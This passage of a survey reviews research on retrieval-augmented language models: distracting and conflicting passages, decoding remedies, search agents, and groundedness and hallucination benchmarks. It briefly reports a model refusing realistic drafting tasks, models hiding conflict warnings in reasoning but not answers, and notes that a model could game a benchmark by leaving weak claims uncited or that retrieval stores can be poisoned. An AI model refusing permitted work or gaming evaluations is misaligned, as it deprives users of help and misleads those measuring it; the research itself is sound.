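| Model | 12 distractors | 20 distractors | 30 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32.7% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 10.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The newest of the three models lost little accuracy as distractors were added, while the other two almost stopped giving correct answers. Bal and Puhan had found that irrelevant passages hardly hurt GPT-4o-mini's performance, but they gave it only ten passages per question and hadn't chosen any of them to mislead it.

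Earlier research found that models got "lost in the middle", meaning that they used a document well at the start or end of a long prompt but often missed it in between. Pham and colleagues found no such pattern. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy varied little with the position of the right document, even among 30 distractors, and Llama-4-Scout did slightly better when the right document came later. Reordering passages is therefore likely to help newer models less than removing misleading ones.

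### Web search and curated evidence

In fact checking, much can depend on whether the evidence is decisive. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or reply that they had too little information. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims and uses macro F1, a score from 0 to 1. For each rating, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that rating with the share of claims with that rating that it finds. Macro F1 is the average of these six scores, weighted equally.

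From memory alone, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3, and versions trained to reason scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Google's two Gemini models did worse with search than without. The Gemini models almost never cited a web page, whereas GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers.

DeVerna and colleagues also built a curated store of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the models the three, six or nine that best matched each claim. With nine summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90 without any web search. Giving six summaries to the version of GPT-4o that could search raised its score by 0.16.

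The researchers conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their experiment supports the point about access better than the point about reasoning. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the retriever included the right summary for 98% of claims when it returned six or nine summaries. A model could therefore score well by finding the matching claim and copying its rating. For a claim that no one has checked, the store would contain no verdict, and the model would have to weigh the evidence itself or abstain.

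## Conflict: when the passages disagree with the model's memory

Passages can settle a question and still contradict the answer the model would have given without them. A model trained before the final of the 2026 men's football World Cup may name Argentina as world champions, while a current news report names Spain. Here the model should follow the report. If a passage gives London as the capital of Poland, the model should keep its own answer. Both examples are from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), which adopts an earlier survey's division of knowledge conflicts into three kinds:

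- Context-memory conflict: a passage contradicts the model's memory. ("Context" is the researchers' word for text in the prompt.)
- Inter-context conflict: two passages contradict each other.
- Intra-memory conflict: the memory itself is inconsistent, so the model answers differently when someone rewords the question.

Most experiments concern context-memory conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of intra-memory conflict.

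### Which answer the evidence favours

Suppose a model, from memory alone, gives answer A a probability of 0.7, answer B 0.2 and all other answers together 0.1. The retriever then returns a passage that gives B as the answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, multiplies each answer's probability by the chance that the source would give B if that answer were true, then scales the results to add up to 1.

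Suppose also that the source is right 80% of the time, so if B is true, it gives B with a probability of 0.8. How often it gives B by mistake depends on the kind of errors it makes. Typing errors scatter over many wrong answers, so any particular one might turn up only 2% of the time:

P(B | passage) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 0.16 / 0.176 ≈ 0.91

A common misconception, by contrast, produces the same wrong answer again and again. (Pages that get the capital of Australia wrong probably name Sydney.) If all the source's errors point to B, it gives B 20% of the time when B is false:

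P(B | passage) = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

A now has a probability of 0.44, so B is only slightly more likely. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, answering B has no net benefit on average, and the most useful reply would probably mention both answers.

To choose between A and B, the model needs only one number about the source. This is L, the chance that the source gives B if B is true, divided by the chance that it gives B if A is true:

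P(B | passage) / P(A | passage) = L × P(B) / P(A)

L is 0.8 / 0.02 = 40 when the errors are scattered across different answers and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 when they all give B. The odds from memory were 3.5 to 1 in favour of A, so B is more likely in both cases. But if the model had given A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.05, odds of 18 to 1, it should switch to B when L is 40 and keep A when L is 4. It is therefore wrong for the model to always follow the passage or to always trust its memory.

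More passages help only if they are independent. When the errors all point to B, a second independent source that gives B raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.8, while a copy of the first source leaves it at 0.5. The passage and the model's memory may not be independent either, since the model may have learned its answer from the same website.

In practice, nobody knows these numbers exactly. Models are often overconfident, and few sources have a known error rate. Even a strong memory of a fact that changes, such as who holds a title, is weak evidence of what is true now.

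### Early experiments: stubborn and receptive models

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by editing passages. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US had fought in the First World War. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and measured

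memorization ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of questions on which the model still gave the original answer and p_s the share on which it gave the substitute.

For a T5 model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on its training questions but only 1.5% on test questions whose answers had not appeared in training. Much of the memory that overrode the passages therefore came from the question-and-answer training itself. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. It also rose when the researchers trained the model with a worse retriever, presumably because the passages were less useful.

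Using many passages reduced the problem. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads all its passages together.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that word swaps made the passages too incoherent to believe. After one swap, a passage gave London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." They therefore had ChatGPT write whole passages in support of a wrong or different answer, such as one describing the royal palace in Néma, "capital of the Kingdom of France". They also tried mixtures of passages for and against the model's own answer. On PopQA, the memorization ratios were:

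| Passages supporting the model's own answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With only opposing passages, both models nearly always gave up their own answer. Xie and colleagues describe the results for mixed evidence as a strong confirmation bias, but Bayes' rule only partly supports that description. Two equally reliable passages that disagree cancel out, so the model should keep the answer it already favoured. GPT-4 did so in only 65.4% of cases, which is too low by this standard. When two passages opposed its answer and one supported it, GPT-4 kept its answer in 50.3% of cases. That is harder to justify, unless its memory was very strong or the two opposing passages came from the same source.

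The order of the passages also mattered, although order is no evidence of which passage is correct. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when the opposing passage came first. GPT-4's ratio hardly changed.

These experiments mostly tested whether a passage could override the model's answer. A model that ignored every passage would get a perfect score on a test that contained only false passages, so Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) included cases in *ClashEval* where the passage was right and the model was wrong. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, and changed the answers in the source documents by small or large amounts.

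| Model | Passage wrong: model followed it | Passage wrong: model kept its right answer | Passage right: model followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |

In the remaining cases, the models gave some other answer. Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed correct passages equally often, but Claude Opus followed incorrect ones about half as often as GPT-4o did, so it was better at telling them apart and not just less likely to follow passages in general.

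The models' reliance on passages also varied roughly as it should. They followed a passage less often when its answer was far from their own or when they were confident in their own. For each 10-point rise in a model's confidence, its chance of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It rejected passages that gave 3, 12 or 300 mg and accepted the one that gave 30 mg, but it also accepted one that gave 45 mg, a plausible overdose.

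### What current models do

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 PopQA questions. In a second version, the model first answered the question and then received the sentence as a conflicting new source. A third version, with 100 questions, told the model that the document might contain errors and to use its own knowledge instead. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

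| Model | Sentence before the question | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The models' lack of knowledge doesn't explain the results, although without the false sentence GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 52%. In another version, the prompt reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, and it followed the false sentence about 98% of the time whether that answer had been right or wrong. A model that weighed the sentence against its own confidence should have followed it less often when its earlier answer was right. The popularity of the subject did make a difference once models had committed to an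 answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then followed the false sentence on 95.3% of questions about little-known subjects and 71.7% of those about well-known ones.

The first prompt leaves it unclear whether the user wants the truth or the answer in the sentence, and the models may have assumed the second. The low figures in the last column suggest that the three commercial models can resist the sentence's answer when instructed to. Such an instruction does not solve the problem for RAG, because a model that follows it will also ignore correct passages. Neither prompt includes an instruction to weigh the sentence against the model's memory.

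Whichever answer a model chooses, it can also tell the user about the conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They chose 86 exam-style questions on health, psychology and economics that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and had a language model write documents supporting a wrong answer. They then gave the models a multiple-choice test that used these questions and two older collections of conflicts. The models usually adopted the false answer, except on the collection whose claims were the most obviously false. Only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict.

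Most often, a model adopted the false answer without mentioning a conflict. Sometimes, particularly with Gemini and Qwen, it mentioned the conflict but adopted the false answer anyway. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned conflicts more often in their written reasoning than in their answers, so a user who saw only the answers would have missed some of the warnings.

Luo and colleagues then gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a false document. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. For all five models, warnings became rarer as the documents became more plausible, from nearly every response for the least plausible to about a quarter for the most plausible. Some decline is reasonable, since a plausible claim is more likely to be true. But these are also the errors that users are least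 likely to catch themselves. (The plausibility ratings came from the models, not from human experts.)

Small changes in a prompt can matter as much as the evidence. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 open models false statements about facts such as capitals, authors and companies. Changing only the wording of the question changed the share of answers drawn from memory by up to 95 percentage points (their abstract says 80). With Pythia-2.8B, an older model, inserting about 128 tokens on plant-cell biology between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In some other model families, unrelated text had the opposite effect. Larger models relied more on memory overall, as in the earlier studies. Further training after the initial stage lowered the share of answers from memory by 12.7 points in the Qwen3 family but raised it by 20.9 points in one version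 of Ministral-3.

Models may be more likely to resist passages about facts that change, even though people most need retrieval for those facts. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the most consistent sign that a passage will fail to persuade a model is that the fact is changeable or disputed. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but most of those questions concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film.

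### Where the network settles a conflict

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, and an MLP block, which works on each position separately and seems to hold many stored facts. One might therefore expect attention to favour the passage and the MLPs to favour memory. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports this pattern in models that process images, when a picture contradicts what the model has learned. The attention heads that most strongly favoured either side were mostly in the last layers.

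Fouilhé and colleagues found similar timing in text models. They used the logit lens, which converts each layer's internal state into next-word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In every model family they tested, the remembered answer and the answer in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

Researchers have also tried to control whether a model follows the passage or its memory. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes earlier work that shifted models either way by disabling selected attention heads, and other work that found a single direction in one layer's internal state that acts like a "knob" for reliance on the prompt. But a study that Fouilhé and colleagues discuss found that heads favouring the passage and heads favouring memory could swap roles when the conflict changed slightly. Even with a dependable method of control, someone would still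 have to decide how much the model should rely on each passage.

### Two remedies and what they cost

Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, changes how a program picks the next token, without any training. The model computes its scores for the next token twice, with and without the passage, and the program combines them:

p(y) = softmax[ (1 + α) × logit(y | passage, question) − α × logit(y | question) ]

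A logit is the network's raw score for a token y. Both logits also depend on the answer so far. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If α is 0, the model answers as usual. A higher α favours tokens that the passage made more likely.

Suppose the passage in the example above moves the model's probabilities from 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B to 0.5 and 0.45, with 0.05 left for other answers. The model would still answer A. With α = 1, the formula squares each new probability, divides the square by the old probability and rescales the results, which gives A about 0.26 and B about 0.73.

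This amounts to raising L to the power of 1 + α. The model's own shift corresponds to an L of 3.15, which context-aware decoding raises to 3.15² ≈ 9.9. The formula doesn't account for the source's reliability. If the source's errors scatter, the right value is 40, so 9.9 is an improvement. If they all point to B, the right value is 4, so 9.9 gives the passage too much weight.

The method suits summarisation, where the output is judged against the document, and Shi and colleagues report a 14.3% gain on factuality measures for LLaMA. It is riskier when the passage may be wrong or irrelevant. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested the same kind of formula on questions about images and found that it worked well with good retrieval but got significantly worse as retrieval quality fell.

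Newer methods vary the adjustment. *CoCoA* (2025) bases it on confidence. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) bases it on how severe the conflict is, but still aims to make the model follow the passage. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) criticises existing methods of this type for always favouring the passage.

Wu and colleagues tested a correction that can favour either the passage or the model's memory. The model answers with and without the passage, and the method compares its confidence in each answer with its usual confidence in that setting. It then keeps the answer that ranks higher. With this correction, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model wrongly followed the passage in 10.7% of all conflicts, down from 30.4%, but wrongly kept its own answer in 8.5%, up from 2.1%.

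As a training remedy, Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to T5's training data, with the substituted answer labeled as correct. The memorization ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. With unaltered passages, accuracy on questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, so the model had apparently learned to use the passages better.

But the researchers achieved this by rewarding the model for answering "Taiwan". When a passage is wrong, a model with a low memorization ratio repeats the error. Before this training, T5 had some protection against absurd passages. When the researchers replaced a date or number with a name, it kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. They didn't report whether that protection survived, but the training would probably weaken it. That would help anyone who planted false documents in the store.

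### Search agents that start from their own guesses

Because a search agent decides what to look for, its memory can conflict with the evidence before it has read anything. Fan and colleagues (2026) asked in *LiveBrowseComp* whether agents use the web to discover answers or to confirm what they already suspect. They first gave six models, without any tools, four attempts at each question in OpenAI's BrowseComp. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, and the others answered about 20% or more.

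They then used BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed store, and removed every document that supported an answer. The agents could still search, but found only irrelevant or misleading documents. Again counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right, the results were:

| Model | No search | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
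| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that agents depend on their memory and use search mainly for confirmation, so they fail when confirmation is missing. They argue that a good agent would keep a plausible answer when its search found nothing. But the result could also mean that the agents depend on search more than on memory. If they had relied only on memory, removing documents should have made little difference. Something in the search changed or suppressed answers they could otherwise have given.

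The two conditions also differed in their instructions. The prompt without search told models to make their best educated guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to research rigorously, note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. Some of the drop may therefore come from models abstaining, which would be the right response to a store with no evidence. The paper doesn't separate abstentions from wrong answers, so it can't show how much of the drop came from misleading documents.

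More direct evidence comes from the search logs, in which the researchers traced where each query's key information first appeared. For more than half of the queries, it came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document. This share rose as a search went on, reaching 70–80% according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time.

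Starting from a guess can improve a query, for example when the agent guesses the likely technical terms. It becomes a problem when the agent keeps a guess that the results don't fit, as in the search for a ramen shop that kept returning to Ichiran. The low use of evidence is therefore more worrying than the origin of the queries, although a three-round limit may miss evidence that an agent used later.

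To reduce the role of memory, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions, called LiveBrowseComp. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the test. They drew on databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes, and left out widely covered events. One question asks for the title of an eight-minute film from March 2026, giving clues about its themes and production companies. Checkers discarded a question if they could answer it from older pages, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

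Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, average accuracy over four attempts was much lower than on BrowseComp:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |

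The paper describes the drop as 25 to 40 points, but in its own results the drops for all 11 models range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average about 29. People using web search solved 30% of BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones in similar time, which suggests that the new questions are not much harder in themselves. This result doesn't rule out other differences, such as BrowseComp questions and answers leaking into training data. The rankings also changed less than the paper implies. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart.

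The experiments are good evidence that memory inflates scores on older search tests, and that a high score on them doesn't show how well an agent finds something new. They don't show that agents ignore evidence. On the recent questions, memory alone was nearly useless, yet agents with search answered 28–43% correctly, so almost all of those answers must have depended on what they found. On the older questions, an agent may have guessed the answer and then found a page that confirmed it. The reader can check that page, but would need a separate test to find out whether it affected the answer, such as removing the page and running the agent again.

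## Grounded and correct: two different standards for an answer

A system can follow its passages exactly and be wrong, or ignore them and be right. Researchers therefore judge answers by two standards: an answer is grounded if the supplied passages support it, and correct if it is true. Suppose a firm now gives new parents 16 weeks of leave, and an employee asks the firm's assistant how long the leave is. All four combinations can occur:

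| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The search returns the current policy, and the assistant answers "16 weeks". | The search returns last year's policy, and the assistant answers "12 weeks", as that policy states. |
| Ungrounded | The search returns only the rules on sick leave, and the assistant guesses "16 weeks". | The search returns the current policy, but the assistant answers "18 weeks". |

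If the employee opens the passage, she can see that it supports neither of the ungrounded answers. But last year's policy will confirm the wrong answer, "12 weeks". Groundedness is easier to check than correctness because it requires only the answer and the passages, while correctness requires evidence from elsewhere.

When the documents are the authoritative record, groundedness may be the right standard. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The provider's documents settle the question, and anything the model learned in training may be out of date or apply to another plan. But a doctor who asks for the maximum dose of a drug needs the correct figure, even if the retrieved page has a misprint.

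A simple sum links the two standards:

share of claims that are correct = G·t + (1 − G)·u

G is the share of claims that are grounded, t is the share of grounded claims that are true, and u is the share of ungrounded claims that are true. If G = 0.9, t = 0.95 and u = 0.5, then 90.5% of the claims are correct. Grounding every claim would raise this to 95%, and only better passages could raise it further. Grounding more claims can make an answer less accurate if the passages are poor and the model is well informed. For example, if t = 0.6 and u = 0.9, raising G from 0.5 to 1 lowers the share of correct claims from 75% to 60%.

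### How researchers measure groundedness

The usual method splits an answer into separate claims and has a judge, normally another language model, compare each claim with the passages. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the rules for a free trial. The retrieved text has four sentences. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity. The trial lasts 14 days. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days. The answer contains five claims:

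| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users. | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required. | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days. | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension of the trial. | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support. | Baseless (the text doesn't mention it) |

Each claim has to make sense by itself, so the program that splits the answer must replace pronouns and keep words such as "not" and "only". The support for a claim may also be spread across several sentences. The claim about the extension needs three of the four sentences, so a judge that read only two at a time would miss its support. RT4CHART therefore compares each claim first with short overlapping stretches of text, which makes contradictions easier to spot, and then with the whole text.

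Researchers turn these labels into a score in two ways. Some report the share of claims that are grounded, which is 40% for the answer about the free trial, while others fail the whole answer if any claim is ungrounded, as this one would. The gap between the two scores grows as answers get longer. If each claim has a 95% chance of being grounded, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has only about a 60% chance of being fully grounded (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). Scores by claim and scores by answer are therefore not comparable, even when both are called a hallucination rate.

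### Where the measure misleads

Bal and Puhan also scored groundedness in their comparison of retrieval methods for biomedical questions. GPT-4o-mini's answers scored between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved passages, and 0.978 with no passages. Bal and Puhan call the second figure an artefact, because the scoring software checked for claims that contradicted the passages, and with no passages there was nothing to contradict. Under the labels in the table above, every claim in the answers without passages would be baseless. Those answers also scored by far the lowest for addressing the question.

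This flaw probably also affects the scores with passages, because a claim that the passages neither support nor contradict would pass. Bal and Puhan conclude that their prompt, which told the model to use only the passages, effectively suppresses hallucination. Their scores can't establish that, especially as GPT-4o-mini graded its own answers.

Vague answers can also score well on grounding. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a detailed report. Replying that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges would be fully grounded but almost useless. Judges in this test therefore disqualify answers that don't address the request.

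The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with human ratings of 320 answers. GPT-5's verdicts matched the human ratings on 72% of the answers and Gemini's on 76%. Labeling every answer grounded would have matched about 79% of the ratings but found no errors. The researchers chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to identifying grounded and ungrounded answers. The published figures imply that GPT-5 correctly flagged 46 of the 68 ungrounded answers and Gemini 33. They also imply that more than half of the answers each judge flagged were grounded according to the human ratings.

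Human labels aren't fully reliable either. RAGTruth is a widely used collection of RAG answers in which people marked the hallucinated stretches. When other annotators re-examined 408 of its answers, the number of marked stretches rose from 86 to 865. A detector that caught the unmarked hallucinations would have lost points for false alarms under the old labels. Yu and colleagues then checked 2,675 answers themselves and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as were originally labeled.

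Developers use detectors of this kind to catch ungrounded claims before users read them. Of the 408 re-examined answers, RT4CHART flagged 71.8% of those that contained an ungrounded claim, and 84.5% of the answers it flagged did contain one. It was much less accurate at marking the exact words that were ungrounded.

Checking every claim with a second model takes time. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) instead measures how far the generator's internal activations lie from a vector representing the passages. With Llama-3-8B on medical questions, this method ranked an ungrounded answer as riskier than a grounded one 94.2% of the time. GPT-4o as a judge did so 94.8% of the time, but it took more than five seconds per answer, while LatentAudit took less than a millisecond. Answers with partial support were the hardest cases. On questions that need several facts, LatentAudit's figure was 99.3%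 when the passages contradicted the answer and 85.5% when they supported only part of it. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet don't normally give.

### HalluHard: hard questions with and without search

The most direct evidence on how far search reduces ungrounded claims comes from *HALLUHARD*, a February 2026 test by Fan, Delsad and colleagues (a different group from the one behind LiveBrowseComp). The paper defines a hallucination as output with no support in either the knowledge in the model's weights or the documents in its prompt. Errors that come from irrelevant search results, outdated training data or faulty reasoning don't count, so a model that repeats a falsehood from its training text is not hallucinating by this definition.

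Outsiders can't check what a commercial model's training text contained, so the researchers instead told each model to cite a source for every factual claim. A judge searched the web and checked whether the source existed as cited and whether its full text supported the claim. A claim counted as hallucinated if it failed either check. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists but doesn't support the claim, because it requires SimpleQA's questions to have answers that don't change over time.

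HalluHard measures whether claims are grounded in the sources a model cites, not whether they are true. A false statement passes if it appears in a real source, while an incorrect year in the citation is enough to fail a true statement about a court case. The judge also examines only cited claims, so a model could improve its score by leaving its weakest claims uncited.

The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model wrote two follow-up questions for each, so every conversation had three answers. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per answer. For programming, they used all 200 conversations and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any invented package, import or function. The averages below therefore combine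 rates per claim with rates per answer.

| Field | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. The reduction for Opus 4.5 was nearly as big as the gap between GPT-5.2-thinking without search and GPT-5-nano, the weakest OpenAI model in the test (85.1%). The researchers tested search on only these two models, because their judge couldn't open the links that Gemini returned and the open-weight models had no built-in search.

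Hallucination rates rose with search in two cases, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on programming. Each rate is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 answers, so differences this small could easily be chance. Reasoning effort made a bigger difference on the legal questions. Without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 28.8% of claims at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, so its lowest rate without search was well below its 35.6% with search.

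For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported the two checks separately:

| Model | Source wrong or non-existent | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, both models nearly always cited real works, but they often cited them for claims the works didn't contain. One reason is that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so a model might have only a title and a short extract to work from. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic sources. Fan and colleagues think this difference is the likely reason for the gap between the models. Some of Opus 4.5's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources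 that are easier to read, rather than from reading them more carefully.

Errors also carried over from one answer to the next. Hallucination rates rose as a conversation went on in every field except programming, where follow-up questions tended to become narrower. On research questions, between 3.7% and 20.5% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later. An early mistake becomes part of the input for the model's next answer.

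In a separate test with 350 short questions, models invented more answers about real but obscure artworks and papers than about fictitious ones. They abstained more often when the item was fictitious. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training data, so a guess has a chance of being right. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess.

The judge is more reliable than those in FACTS, at least on the small sample that people checked. On about 120 claims from answers to research questions, it agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content. The annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. An error rate of about 12% on content is small compared with a fall from 83.9% to 29.5%, but it makes the exact figures uncertain.

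Hallucination rates are much lower on easier tests. An OpenAI chart shows rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for five reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5-thinking, with browsing on. The tests were LongFact and FActScore, which ask for long answers on subjects that the web mostly covers well. HalluHard uses obscure material and requires a supporting source for each claim, so neither its results nor OpenAI's give a hallucination rate for language models in general.

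### Law and medicine

HalluHard took many of its legal questions from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), an audit of retrieval-based legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The researchers fixed their design in advance, put more than 200 questions to the tools, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it, so an answer had to meet both standards to pass. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

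Thomson Reuters objected that the audit included kinds of questions its customers rarely ask, and said its own product was about 90% accurate in internal tests. The objection is reasonable as a point about how often lawyers would meet such errors, since an audit with many difficult questions will find more of them. But the errors still matter, because a lawyer can't tell from a confident answer whether the question was a difficult one. The audit's 17–33% isn't comparable with HalluHard's 33.0% and 35.6%, because the audit counted whole answers and HalluHard counted claims.

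HalluHard's medical questions cover published guidelines, such as those of the British health body NICE. Search made a large difference, but even with it, the cited sources did not support 29.2% of Opus 4.5's claims and 48.8% of GPT-5.2-thinking's. These figures include the few cases where the citation itself was wrong. The questions resemble a written exam, so the results don't measure how often an answer would mislead a doctor about a particular patient.

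HealthBench Professional, a test built around how clinicians use such models, comes closer to that. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as corrected on 22 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. OpenAI deducts points from answers of more than 2,000 characters, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the test's criteria. Without this adjustment, the scores would be 68.2 and 64.1. The scores measure the overall quality of the answers, so they can't separate ungrounded claims from incorrect ones or isolate the effect of retrieval.

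### FACTS: separate tests for memory, search and documents

The FACTS Leaderboard, which Cheng and colleagues at Google published in December 2025, gives models separate scores for correctness and groundedness. Its closed-book test has 2,104 short questions with answers in Wikipedia, and its search test has 1,884 questions that mostly take several steps. Both count correct answers. The grounding test gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that calls for a long response based only on that document. A response passes if every claim is grounded and it addresses the request. (A fourth test, on images, is left out here.)

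| Model | Closed-book | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
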